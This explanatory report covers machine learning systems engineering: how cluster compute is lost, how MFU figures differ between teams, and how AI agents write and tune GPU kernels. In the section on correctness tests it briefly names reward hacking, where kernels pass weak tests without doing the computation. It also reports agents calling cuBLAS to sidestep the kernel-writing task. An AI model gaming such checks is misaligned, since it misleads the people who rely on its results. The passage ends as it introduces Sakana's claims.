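# Automating machine learning systems engineering: kernels, distributed training, failure recovery and the supply of compute

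## Where a cluster's computing capacity is lost

Machine learning systems engineering is the work of making the programs that train AI models run fast, and keep running, on large clusters of specialized chips. Systems engineers write low-level code for the chips, divide a model's training among thousands of them, schedule jobs on shared machines, and find and repair failures. The field exists because a cluster delivers only part of the arithmetic its chips could do in theory, often less than a third. AI systems now do some of this work. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the Allen Institute for AI for training models of more than a trillion parameters, and reports that AI tools helped write it, including the routines that run on the chips.

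### Accelerators, kernels and the training step

An accelerator is a chip for parallel arithmetic. The common kinds are the graphics processing unit (GPU), mostly from NVIDIA, and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). Nearly all the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, and recent accelerators have dedicated circuits for it, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores. According to *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA's H100 has 132 processors. In each processor, the tensor cores do 4,096 floating-point operations per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers, while the general-purpose circuits do 256 on 32-bit numbers.

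A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two such numbers. The H100's peak speed is 989 trillion FLOP per second, based on 132 processors each performing 4,096 FLOP per cycle at 1.83 billion cycles per second. This assumes that every tensor core is busy in every cycle at the top clock rate, which no real program achieves. When Pedersen and colleagues timed a large matrix multiplication that ran without pause, the chip's power and heat controls limited the clock to an average of 1.35 billion cycles per second, about 74% of the top rate.

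A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator. A training program consists largely of kernels, which an ordinary processor (CPU) in the same machine launches one after another. Each kernel typically reads its inputs from the accelerator's main memory, computes, and writes the result back. How a kernel divides its work determines how much of the chip it keeps busy. Matrix multiplication kernels, for instance, process tiles of a fixed size and fill any incomplete tiles with zeros, which the chip then multiplies too. In the NVIDIA tests, this added 2 to 3% to the arithmetic on average for large matrices of convenient dimensions, and more than 50% for some small ones.

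A language model is a large set of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them until the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. In one training step, each chip or group of chips takes a share of a batch of text. In the forward pass, it computes the model's predictions layer by layer and keeps the intermediate results, called activations. In the backward pass, it works from the last layer to the first and computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. The chips then exchange and combine their gradients, and a routine called the optimizer uses the result to update the parameters. No chip can continue until the exchange is complete, so the slowest chip limits the speed of training.

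*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates the arithmetic in a training step at about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The forward pass takes 2 FLOP, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as much. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs roughly 420 billion FLOP for every token in its training text.

Much of a systems engineer's work is finding out why chips wait. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes some typical cases from training the company's language model Beam on 6,144 GPUs. Engineers fixed two of the problems without any new idea about machine learning. In the first, a kernel for normalization, a minor operation, occupied so many of each chip's processors that the kernels for exchanging data between chips had no room to run. Switching to another library's version cut the step time by 10%. In the second,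 Python's automatic memory clean-up was running on different machines at different times and delaying the rest. The engineers turned off the automatic clean-up and ran it on all machines together every 50 steps.

### From peak speed to useful compute

The arithmetic that ends up in trained models is a product of five terms:

useful compute = peak FLOP per second × time × allocation × goodput × MFU

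The cluster's owner has paid for peak speed multiplied by time. The other three factors are fractions between 0 and 1. Google measures the efficiency of its own TPUs in almost the same way. In *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025) multiply "scheduling goodput", "runtime goodput" and "program goodput", which correspond closely to allocation, goodput and MFU. Breaking output into factors like these lets an operator trace a fall in output to one layer of the system.

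Allocation is the share of a cluster's chip-hours that the scheduler assigns to jobs. Some capacity is lost because a large job needs all its chips at once, often in neighboring positions, so gaps too small for any waiting job stay empty. Operators also hold chips back deliberately. Reflection gave its main job 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the other eight as spares, running low-priority work on them in the meantime. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) reports average utilization of 83% and 85% for two clusters at Meta, measured by how many chips were occupied rather than how much arithmetic they did. Google's scheduling goodput is above 95% for jobs of every size, under a stricter definition that counts only the time when all of a job's chips are up together. A chip assigned to a hung job still counts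 as fully allocated, because allocation doesn't measure what happens after the assignment.

Goodput is the share of a run's wall-clock time spent on training steps that are kept in the final result. The rest is lost to interruptions. When a machine fails, the whole job stops, restarts from its last saved copy and repeats the steps since then. Beam's main training run lasted 21.9 days and had a goodput of 77.0%. After a round of fixes, goodput over the last fifth of the steps was 92.3%.

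Definitions vary here too. Reflection's 21.9 days include 1.7 days in which the company used the cluster for other purposes; without them, the run would score about 83%. The related ratio in Kokolis et al. counts a job's hours in the queue as lost. This is a fair measure of a researcher's delay, but it overstates the loss of capacity on a full cluster, where other jobs are using the chips during those hours.

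Goodput also doesn't measure how fast the training steps run. After each restart, Beam's training took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal speed, and Reflection counts this slowdown in MFU. Multiplying goodput by MFU therefore accounts for the slowdowns only if the MFU used is the run's average (18%) rather than the steady-state figure (21%).

Model FLOP utilization, or MFU, is the arithmetic a model's training strictly requires per second, divided by the peak speed of the chips used. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) has the formula in the form that Google introduced with its PaLM model in 2022:

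MFU = tokens per second × (6N + 12LHQT) / peak FLOP per second

N is the number of parameters. The second term covers attention, the operation in which each token uses information from other tokens in its text. L is the number of layers, H the number of attention heads in each layer, Q the size of a head and T the length of the text in tokens. For short texts, the first term is much larger than the second. If a cluster of H100s trains the 70-billion-parameter model at 940 tokens per second per chip, its MFU is about 40%.

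The other 60% goes to waiting for data from the chip's own memory or from other chips, gaps before the CPU launches the next kernel, arithmetic that the formula does not count, and the lowered clock. Monitoring tools often show a different number, called "GPU utilization". *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains that this number may stay high while MFU falls, because a chip that spends its time moving data still counts as busy.

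A run can reach a high MFU and still teach the model little, because MFU doesn't measure how good the training method is. MFU also covers only the chips that do the training. In reinforcement learning, where a model practices on tasks and learns from its scores, most of the chips generate the practice attempts. Reflection used 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs to generate attempts for every GPU that trained the model, so the trainer's MFU covered only about a sixth to a fifth of the GPUs.

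### A worked example

A cluster with an allocation of 0.80, a goodput of 0.85 and an MFU of 0.40, all respectable values, uses about 27% of its peak computing capacity (0.80 × 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.272).

| Stage | Share of peak left | Lost at this stage | Extra output if this factor alone were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation 0.80 | 80% | 20 points | 25% |
| Goodput 0.85 | 68% | 12 points | 18% |
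| MFU 0.40 | 27% | 41 points | 150% |

Over 30 days, 10,000 H100s have a peak capacity of 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP but deliver 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP of useful compute. Ignoring the compute used for attention, that is enough to train the 70-billion-parameter model on about 17 trillion tokens, compared with 61 trillion at peak capacity.

Eliminating every loss would increase the cluster's useful computation by at most a factor of 3.7, the inverse of 0.272. If the clock cannot stay above 74% of its top rate under heavy load, as in the H100 test, the limit is nearer 2.7. Low MFU plainly accounts for most of the lost capacity. But the factors multiply, so raising MFU from 0.40 to 0.44 adds 10%, and so does raising allocation from 0.80 to 0.88, which may be far easier.

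The factors also interact. Wongpanich and colleagues point out that faster steps can lower runtime goodput, because overhead then takes up a larger share of the run. Suppose a 100-hour run has 85 productive hours and MFU rises from 0.40 to 0.50. The productive part shrinks to 68 hours. If the 15 lost hours don't change, the run takes 83 hours and is 20% faster, rather than the 25% expected from MFU alone.

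### Why published MFU figures are hard to compare

The definition of MFU looks exact, but two teams with the same chips and the same speed can publish very different values.

MFU figures are hard to compare partly because papers divide by different peak speeds. Accelerators compute faster in formats with fewer bits. The H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit format BF16 and at 1,978 trillion in the 8-bit format FP8, so a job that sustains 400 trillion has an MFU of 40% by the first figure and 20% by the second. Tao and colleagues divide by the 16-bit peak even when a run computes in 8 bits, and *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, also uses the 16-bit peak. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* prescribes the peak of whichever format the run uses.

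NVIDIA's engineers encountered this problem on a 6,144-GPU run that mixed 4-, 8- and 16-bit arithmetic. They weighted the denominator of MFU by the share of work in each format. When they switched to 16-bit arithmetic alone for debugging, the reported MFU rose even though each chip's throughput stayed about the same.

Recomputation also makes utilization figures confusing. The activations from the forward pass take up a lot of memory, so engineers often discard some and recompute them during the backward pass. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) separates model FLOP, which exclude this repeated work, from hardware FLOP, which include it. If a run repeats its whole forward pass, the chips do 8 FLOP per parameter per token where the model requires 6, so an MFU of 40% corresponds to a hardware utilization of 53%. Full recomputation raised the time for a single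 layer of a 22-billion-parameter model from 19.6 to 27.2 milliseconds. Finding enough memory to avoid recomputation makes training faster and raises MFU, but hardware utilization may hardly change or even fall, so MFU is the better measure of progress.

MFU is even harder to interpret for sparse models. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion for any one token. Careful MFU calculations count only these active parameters, since counting all of them would inflate Beam's MFU about 21-fold. But much of the load on the cluster depends on the total. Tao and colleagues explain that the cluster has to store every expert, synchronize its gradients and update it. In their early tests, throughput fell as they added experts, although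 the useful work per token hardly changed. A sparse model at 20% MFU may therefore reflect better engineering than a dense one at 40%.

Software can also miscount the operations used to calculate MFU. Pedersen and colleagues examined a sparse-model job on 288 GPUs whose reported MFU of 54.27% made it look like one of the best in NVIDIA's fleet. The training framework's calculation treated the experts as working on vectors of 2,048 numbers, but the model first compressed those vectors to 512. The corrected MFU was 18.45%.

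Methods of counting attention operations also differ. In a language model a token draws only on earlier tokens, so about half of the token pairs that the PaLM formula counts are unnecessary. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) leaves them out. Reflection omits the attention term, which made a difference of about 2% for Beam's main run. The choice matters much more for long texts. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers of width 4,096, the full count gives an MFU 13% higher than the halved count at 8,192 tokens, and 71% higher at 131,072.

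Finally, a published number may be the best of several runs. The Allen Institute team, which is unusually open about this, ran the same configuration three times for one model and measured 855, 781 and 740 trillion FLOP per second per GPU. It used 855 as the headline figure. Its headline runs also send tokens to experts at random, which spreads the load evenly. On one model with both figures, throughput fell from 841 to 768 when the router chose the experts.

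MFU remains a good guide for one team that changes one thing at a time on the same chips, but a gap of ten percentage points between companies may only reflect differences in how they calculate it.

### Final runs and experiments

The figures that companies publish mostly describe a final training run, the long job on thousands of chips that produces the model they release. Most research consists of shorter, smaller experiments that test a data mixture, a learning rate or a new architecture and produce models nobody will use. Kokolis and colleagues analyzed eleven months of logs from Meta's two research clusters, covering 4 million jobs. More than 90% of the jobs were smaller than one eight-GPU server, and together they took less than 10% of the GPU time. Jobs on about 4,000 GPUs were less than 1% of the total and took 12% of the capacity. Jobs of 256 GPUs or more took 66% of GPU time in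 one cluster and 52% in the other, so a large part of the capacity went to mid-sized jobs. The logs date from 2024 and earlier, and the largest jobs have grown since.

Final training runs and small experiments lose capacity in different places. A final run occupies so many machines for so long that interruptions are certain, and a team can justify weeks of tuning because every percent saved is worth a great deal. A small experiment usually finishes before anything breaks, but it often runs on untuned code because optimizing an architecture makes little sense when its inventor may drop it the following week.

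Measurements from NVIDIA are consistent with this, though incomplete. Over two weeks, training MFU in a group of its internal clusters averaged about 20%, while its engineers regard 35 to 50% as healthy. MFU data were available for only about a fifth of the workloads, so the true average could be higher or lower. Across 608 jobs from one research group, MFU averaged 25% and did not vary consistently with job size. Jobs on 1,024 GPUs averaged 35%, and jobs on 5,888 GPUs averaged 14%.

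Some of the waste was easy to remove once someone investigated. An experimental robotics model was training on 256 GPUs at far below the expected utilization. A debugging option merged into the shared code was making the machines check on each other before every exchange of data. When the team removed it, utilization rose by a factor of 2.5.

For most experiments, nobody looks for lost capacity, because an engineer's time costs more than the chip-hours it would save. Coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise code in a loop with tools, are making this labor cheap as they take over more of the work. Chips remain scarce, because adding more requires factories, electricity and a great deal of money. An agent could do a week's worth of tuning on a job that no human team would have given an afternoon. The open questions are how much of the lost capacity agents can recover,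 whether the gain comes once or keeps growing, and whether it would be enough to loosen the limit that compute sets on AI research.

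## How an AI system writes and tunes a kernel

Writing kernels is well suited to automation because a computer can evaluate the results. It checks a kernel's output against that of a slow but trusted implementation of the same operation, then measures how long the kernel takes to run. A coding agent can write a kernel, find out within a minute or two whether it works and how fast it runs, and try again hundreds of times.

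### What makes a kernel fast

An accelerator has several layers of memory, and the larger layers are slower. The H100 that Jaber and Jaber tested in *AutoKernel* (2026) has 80 gigabytes of main memory, which delivers at most 3,352 gigabytes per second. A much smaller cache serves all the chip's processors. Each processor also has its own registers, which hold the numbers it is currently using, and a small working store called shared memory. A kernel's inputs pass through these layers on their way from main memory, as do its results on their way back.

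The H100's tensor cores can do about 295 floating-point operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from main memory (989 trillion operations per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second). A kernel that does much less arithmetic per byte is memory-bound, meaning that memory speed limits it and faster arithmetic would not help, while one that does much more is compute-bound. Adding a constant to every 16-bit number in an array takes one operation for every four bytes moved, so it is heavily memory-bound. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of such numbers takes 137 billion operations on about 100 million bytes, or nearly 1,400 per byte, so it is compute-bound as long as the kernel doesn't fetch the same numbers repeatedly.

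Fusion, which combines several operations in one kernel, is the main way to speed up memory-bound work. PyTorch, the most common framework for training models, normally runs each operation as a separate kernel. Suppose a model scales every number in a 1 GB tensor (an array of numbers), then adds a constant, then sets negative values to zero. Each of the three kernels reads 1 GB and writes 1 GB, so together they move 6 GB, which takes 1.8 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes per second. A fused kernel reads each number once, does all three operations while the number is in a register, and writes the result once. It does the same arithmetic but moves only 2 GB, which takes 0.6 milliseconds.

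Matrix multiplication needs tiling to run fast. Every number in the result combines a whole row of one matrix with a whole column of the other. If a kernel fetched the row and column from main memory again for each result, the 4,096 × 4,096 example would move 275 GB and take 82 milliseconds, although the arithmetic needs only 0.14 milliseconds at peak speed. A tiled kernel computes a block of, say, 128 × 128 results together. It loads the 128 rows and 128 columns piece by piece into shared memory and uses each number 128 times, which cuts the traffic to 2.1 GB. The cache supplies much of the remaining data, because neighboring tiles need the same rows or columns.

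Larger tiles reduce memory traffic more, but they take up more of the fast memory and leave fewer tiles to spread over the processors. A rule that picks good tile sizes for every input shape is hard to write because the engineer has to know which shapes the chip's multiplication unit handles most efficiently, how much memory the surrounding operations need, and how the compiler behaves (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*).

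A compute-bound kernel also has to keep the tensor cores supplied with data. Good kernels load the next tile while they multiply the current one, a technique called pipelining. They also use the newest tensor-core instructions, which change between chip generations.

Jaber and Jaber got very different results for the two kinds of kernel. On a large RMSNorm, a normalization step that PyTorch splits into several kernels, a fused version took 96 microseconds instead of 510 and reached 83% of the memory's peak bandwidth. It was nearly three times as fast as the output of torch.compile, PyTorch's own compiler, which fuses operations automatically. But their kernel for the 4,096 × 4,096 multiplication took 494 microseconds, compared with 183 for cuBLAS, NVIDIA's hand-tuned library. The results table describes these kernels as the "starters" that come with the system, so the figures are evidence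 for fusion but provide little evidence of what the agent adds.

*FlashInfer-Bench* (Xing, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models write kernels for serving language models to users. The models' RMSNorm kernels were nearly as fast as the expert library's, or faster. On more than half of the inputs, most of their attention kernels ran at less than half the library's speed, as did their matrix multiplication kernels in one of two programming languages.

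### The loop from specification to next candidate

The automated loop starts with a specification. In FlashInfer-Bench, this lists the input and output tensors, their number formats, and which dimensions are fixed and which vary. Fixed dimensions let the model tune a kernel for one known width instead of every possible width. The specification also contains a plain PyTorch program that defines the correct result. Each specification comes with about 50 inputs, which Xing and colleagues selected by running real models on recorded user prompts.

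The model then writes a candidate, usually in CUDA, NVIDIA's extension of C++, or in Triton, a Python-like language for kernels. A compiler translates it for the chip, and many candidates fail at this point. Of the 32 correctness errors that Xing and colleagues analyzed, 30 were compilation errors, such as calls to functions that don't exist. The model receives the error message and can often repair the code after a few rounds of revision.

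A candidate that compiles goes on to the correctness test. The evaluator can't demand identical numbers, because rounding depends on the order of the additions and a faster kernel usually adds in a different order. FlashInfer-Bench accepts an output y if every element satisfies

|y − y_ref| ≤ ε_abs + ε_rel × |y_ref|

where y_ref is the reference result and the two ε values are the permitted absolute and relative errors. For 8-bit kernels, it requires only a set share of the elements, for example 95%, to pass. Kernels that draw random samples have no single right answer, so the evaluator runs them many times and compares the distribution of results with the expected one.

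AutoKernel tests each candidate in five stages. It tries a small input, then 8 to 10 shapes in three number formats, then inputs likely to cause rounding problems. Next, it runs the same input three times and requires identical bits, which catches processors overwriting each other's results. Finally, it tries dimensions such as 1,023, which can leave an incomplete tile that a kernel may mishandle. A gap in such tests allows reward hacking, where code scores well without doing the required computation.

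Kernels are hard to time accurately because many finish in microseconds. The evaluator reserves the GPU so that no other job disturbs the measurement, runs the kernel a few times to warm up, and averages the times of many more runs. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 10 warm-up and 50 timed runs and empties the cache before each one. Otherwise the inputs might still be in the cache from the previous run, and the kernel would look faster than it is.

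The model can't work out what to change from the running time alone. A profiler records how busy each part of the chip was, but it produces far more numbers than an engineer needs. Han, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Optimize Multi-Scenario CUDA Kernels Like Experts*, built an agent, CUDAMaster, that filters them. If the arithmetic circuits run at more than 30% of their capacity, CUDAMaster classes the kernel as compute-bound. Otherwise, if memory traffic exceeds 30% of its capacity, the kernel is bandwidth-bound. If both are low, it is latency-bound, because the circuits sit idle waiting for individual reads. The model then gets only the readings for that class. The right change depends on the class. Fusion helps a bandwidth-bound kernel, while a latency-bound kernel needs more reads under way at once.

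Finally, the system decides what to keep. AutoKernel keeps a candidate that passes every test and is more than 1% faster than the best so far, and otherwise restores the old code. One round takes about 90 seconds, split evenly between testing, timing and the model's work, so AutoKernel can make 300 to 400 tries in a ten-hour night. It moves to another kernel after five failures in a row or two hours, or when the kernel reaches twice its original speed or 90% of the chip's peak.

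### Four ways to use the feedback

Systems differ mainly in how much of this information returns to the model and how much they spend to get it.

| Method | What returns to the model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot generation | Nothing | One model call per kernel |
| Agent with a profiler | Errors, times and profiler readings from its own attempts | Tens to hundreds of attempts per kernel |
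| Evolutionary search | Earlier programs and their scores, drawn from a large pool | Often thousands of model calls, and an evaluation of every candidate |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards that change the model itself | A training run before the first useful kernel |

Generating a kernel in a single attempt takes little compute, but the result is usually poor. Jaber and Jaber cite the first results on KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 PyTorch problems, where even the best models matched PyTorch's speed in fewer than 20% of cases. Those models are now old, but models trained without feedback still do badly. In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a model only on single attempts, without compiler or profiler output, and another with feedback. The first beat torch.compile on 14% of KernelBench problems, and the second did so on 97%.

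An agent with a profiler costs more per kernel. CUDAMaster divides the work among four roles, each a separate prompt to a language model. A planner reads the filtered profile and proposes a strategy, a coder implements it, a compiler agent chooses build options, and a debugging agent works on results that fail. Han and colleagues report speedups about 35% better than those of Astra, an earlier multi-agent system. Costs vary widely with the design. *CudaForge* (2025) puts an earlier pipeline at about six H100-hours and $5 of model calls per kernel, and presents a simpler two-agent design as a cheaper alternative.

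CUDAMaster and AutoKernel both build only on the fastest kernel so far. This is a weakness because a better design may well be slower in its first version, and the system then discards it.

Evolutionary search keeps such programs. In AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's coding agent, an engineer supplies a working program, marks the blocks that may change and writes a function that scores any version. The search then repeats a cycle:

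1. A sampler draws a parent program from a database, along with other programs as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
2. A language model proposes an edit, in the form of a passage to find and a passage to put in its place.
3. The system applies the edit and runs the evaluator, with quick tests first, so that bad candidates fail cheaply.
4. The new program goes into the database with its scores.

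The database combines two older ideas from evolutionary computing. One keeps the best program of each of many different types, and the other lets several populations develop separately. Both preserve variety, so the search can return later to an approach that first looked unpromising. Novikov and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many quick suggestions and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro to add fewer, better ones. The search needed thousands of model calls, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, had needed millions. This makes it feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours evaluating a single candidate.

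AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that picks tile sizes for a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini on Google's TPUs. The search could change only the tile sizes, so it could not make the kernel's results incorrect. The researchers collected real input shapes, used half of them for the search and tested the resulting rule on the rest. It made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did, and the work took days of automated experiments instead of months of engineering. In a harder test, AlphaEvolve edited the compiler-optimized code of a GPU attention kernel and made the kernel 32% faster. These edits could have broken the kernel, so the system compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct.

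When Novikov and colleagues removed the database, so that every prompt began from the same initial program, results got worse on both mathematical tasks they tried. Even so, much of the work in an evolutionary search is wasted. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of 100 rounds each, across four such systems. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. Most rounds went into branches that did not lead to the final program, which was typically four to six edits away from the starting one. The most common kind of edit adjusted a numerical setting. These runs covered mathematics and programming contests, and in kernels changing a setting can help a lot, as it did with the tile sizes. But an ordinary parameter search would find some of those settings for less money.

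Reinforcement learning changes the model instead of the search around it. Dai and colleagues started from Seed1.6, ByteDance's model with 230 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any token. Few expert CUDA kernels exist to learn from, so they generated problems rather than solutions. A language model stacked up to five standard PyTorch operations into one task, and filters removed tasks that were random, trivial, too slow or too similar to KernelBench. About 6,000 remained. In each task, the model could edit files, compile, test and profile for up to 150 turns, and then received one of four rewards:

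- −1 if the kernel gave wrong results
- 1 if it was correct
- 2 if it was also more than 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch
- 3 if it was more than 5% faster than both ordinary PyTorch and torch.compile

If the reward were the raw speedup, a few huge ratios would dominate training, because some operations are very easy to accelerate. A version trained with that reward produced almost as many correct kernels but far fewer fast ones.

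| Model, on all 250 KernelBench problems | Correct | Faster than torch.compile | Average speedup over torch.compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.6 before training | 74.0% | 27.2% | 0.69× |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.2% | 69.6% | 1.42× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.2% | 66.4% | 1.46× |
| CUDA Agent, raw speedup as reward | 96.8% | 60.4% | 1.25× |
| CUDA Agent | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.11× |

The averages are geometric means over correct kernels only, so failures don't lower them. The paper's abstract gives the share of kernels faster than torch.compile as 100%, 100% and 92% for the three difficulty levels, but the results table gives 97%, 100% and 90%.

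Training was hard to keep stable, and in the first trial performance collapsed after 17 steps. CUDA makes up less than 0.01% of the text that language models learn from, so the model gave very low probabilities to much of the code it had to write. Small rounding differences between the software that generated the attempts and the software that trained on them then caused large errors in the updates. Dai and colleagues solved this by training the model first on single attempts and then on transcripts of successful agent runs. They also trained the network that predicts future rewards before the main run began. The main run then lasted 150 steps, with a batch size of 1,024. If each item in a batch was one attempt, that is about 150,000 attempts, and 128 GPUs were used only to test and time the kernels. This much computing is worthwhile only if the trained model goes on to write a great many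 kernels.

It also has to stay ahead of general models, which improve without any such effort. Stronger models have replaced Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025. Qu and colleagues observe that on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, the results that match expert libraries or top public rankings come from search systems that use unmodified models.

### Building on earlier attempts

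A model that does not learn from its attempts starts each new kernel from scratch, even if it has already written a similar one, so several systems keep a written memory. *Towards Cold-Start Drafting and Continual Refining* (2026) describes EvoKernel, which writes kernels for neural processing units, a less common type of accelerator. With GPT-5.2 and the same number of attempts, sharing one memory across all operations, rather than keeping a separate memory for each, raised the proportion of correct kernels from 3% to 76% on Level 2 of the test set and by 49 percentage points on Level 1. *KernelClaw* (2026) draws on a collection of expert methods and reports that they help beyond what the agent learns from its own attempts. *KLineage* (2026) builds its memory by removing optimizations from finished expert kernels.

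CompoundingKernel, from Amazon, also has a memory, but it keeps a separate archive for each problem and carries no lessons from one problem to the next. Each archive holds every correct kernel with its times and its parent. A controller, which is a language model with no memory of its own, reads the problem's archive, picks any kernel in it as a parent or asks for a new design, and writes one direction to try. A second agent implements that direction and normally stops at its first correct kernel, which goes into the archive. All the agents are copies of Claude Opus 5.5, and more than a thousand ran at once.

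Qu and colleagues ran it on SOL-ExecBench, NVIDIA's benchmark of 235 problems for the B200, a Blackwell chip. As of 11 November 2026, it had a correct kernel for every problem. On the 209 problems in the public rankings, its kernels were on average 4.40 times as fast as NVIDIA's optimized PyTorch baseline, though two were slower than the baseline.

The archive's value is clearest in one search that had reached 9.7 times the baseline speed. The controller requested a new attention kernel that used Blackwell-specific instructions. The first version ran at only 1.5 times the baseline, and a keep-or-revert loop would have discarded it. The next agent found that the kernel was using too many registers and got it to 7.1 times. A third agent combined it with the best parts of another branch and reached 14.0, and its descendants eventually reached 27.4. The best kernel that didn't build on this work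 reached 24.9, so keeping the slow version improved the final result by about 10%. Across all problems, 32% of the best kernels had at least one ancestor that was more than 10% slower than the fastest kernel at the time the search built on it.

Advice helped much less in tests by Qu and colleagues than in EvoKernel. On 233 problems, agents that had to consult reference documents did no better than agents that could choose whether to, and those with the choice soon almost stopped opening the documents. The two findings may be compatible if written lessons help most on unfamiliar hardware. GPT-5.2 was probably writing for a chip that rarely appeared in its training data, while Opus 5.5 could already write good CUDA. Nobody has yet run both tests with one model on both kinds of chip.

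The rate of reliable measurements limited CompoundingKernel. Early in the run, agents had reserved every GPU and more were waiting, but the GPUs were only about 13% busy because each agent held its GPU while a CPU compiled the code. The team moved compilation out of the reserved time and made several other changes at the same time, and the number of candidates evaluated per hour rose 3.6-fold. The measurement rate also explains why the language-model controller did better than a conventional search algorithm. The controller won on 35 of 38 problems when each had 24 hours, but on only 15 when each had the same number of attempts. Its choices were no better, but it made 2.4 times as many correct attempts in 24 hours.

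The first 2% of candidates produced 81% of the total gain in the benchmark's score, and the remaining 98% mostly affected places in the rankings.

### Why the programming language matters

A CUDA programmer decides where each piece of data sits, when it moves and which tensor-core instruction multiplies it. A Triton programmer describes operations on whole tiles and leaves most of those decisions to the compiler. Xing and colleagues compared a Triton kernel and a CUDA kernel that GPT-5 wrote for the same matrix multiplication on a B200. The Triton kernel averaged 0.11 milliseconds and the CUDA kernel averaged 0.5 milliseconds.

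The CUDA kernel had several optimizations. It divided the work into tiles of 128 × 256, arranged shared memory to avoid conflicts, and loaded data in wide blocks. But it did not pipeline the tiles, so it loaded one, waited, multiplied, and waited again. It also used WMMA, an older way of programming the tensor cores. The Triton compiler turned the equivalent line of code into tcgen05 instructions, which NVIDIA introduced with Blackwell. Xing and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the newer instructions. The compiler also added pipelining, and the Triton kernel tried four tile configurations and used the fastest.

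Xing and colleagues attribute models' reliance on older techniques to the scarcity of new GPU instructions in the programs they learn from. Even when the researchers gave GPT-5 the standard optimizations for an attention kernel and guidance on the relevant CUDA features, none of its ten attempts produced a correct kernel that used them. Some agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 avoided the difficulty by calling cuBLAS from their CUDA code. This is sensible in production but teaches a model little about writing kernels, so Xing and colleagues recommend blocking such calls during training.

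They also expected CUDA to eventually allow faster kernels because it gives finer control, and CompoundingKernel supports this. Its agents could choose their language, and they wrote 214 of the 235 final kernels in CUDA and only six in Triton. About 77% of the kernels contained tcgen05 instructions, and every kernel that ranked first on its problem was in CUDA or CuTe DSL, a lower-level alternative to Triton. Language models can therefore overcome GPT-5's difficulty with new instructions, but CompoundingKernel used a different model and a far larger search, so it is unclear which change made the difference.

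The language also affects what an agent can reuse. *MetaKernelBench* (2026) tests whether lessons from a kernel in one language help with the same problem in another. It separates general principles about the problem and the hardware from the code that expresses them. An agent can keep the principles but has to write the code again. This takes a lot of code in CUDA, where the median CompoundingKernel program is about 7,000 lines long and the agents produce programs faster than a person could check them.

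## How fast AI-written kernels are under strict tests

Claimed speeds for AI-written kernels range from half to 100 times that of existing software. A speedup is the running time of a baseline program divided by that of the new kernel, on the same inputs and chip, so a speedup below 1 means the new kernel is slower. Much of the range in claims comes from testers' choices of baseline, inputs, permitted error and chip.

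### What decides a speedup

A kernel's speedup depends on the baseline. Suppose PyTorch takes 1.0 millisecond for a calculation in its ordinary mode and 0.6 with torch.compile, while a hand-tuned library takes 0.4. A new kernel that takes 0.5 milliseconds has a speedup of 2.0 over ordinary PyTorch, 1.2 over torch.compile and 0.8 over the library, so anyone who already uses the library has no reason to switch.

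The shape of the inputs matters because a kernel written for one shape can be faster than a library routine that has to accept any shape. Their values matter because a kernel that works only for positive numbers will pass if the tests contain no others. The permitted error determines which kernels count as correct. The chip and the number format determine whether arithmetic or memory traffic is the bottleneck, so the same change may help on one chip and do nothing on another.

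Benchmarks usually report the geometric mean speedup of correct kernels, so speedups of 2 and 0.5 average to 1. Because failures are left out, a system that solves only the easy problems can have a better average than one that also solves the hard ones but with slow kernels.

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) became the standard test. In each of its 250 problems, the model tries to write a faster replacement for a short PyTorch program. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 chains of operations, such as a matrix multiplication followed by a normalization, and Level 3 has 50 complete networks. In the first results, from early 2025, models rarely matched PyTorch's speed.

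### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Lange, Prasad and colleagues at the start-up Sakana AI made a much larger claim. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (2025) described a system that translated PyTorch programs into CUDA and then improved the CUDA code by evolutionary search. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted speedups "as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch's own kernels, from a system that used several models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1.

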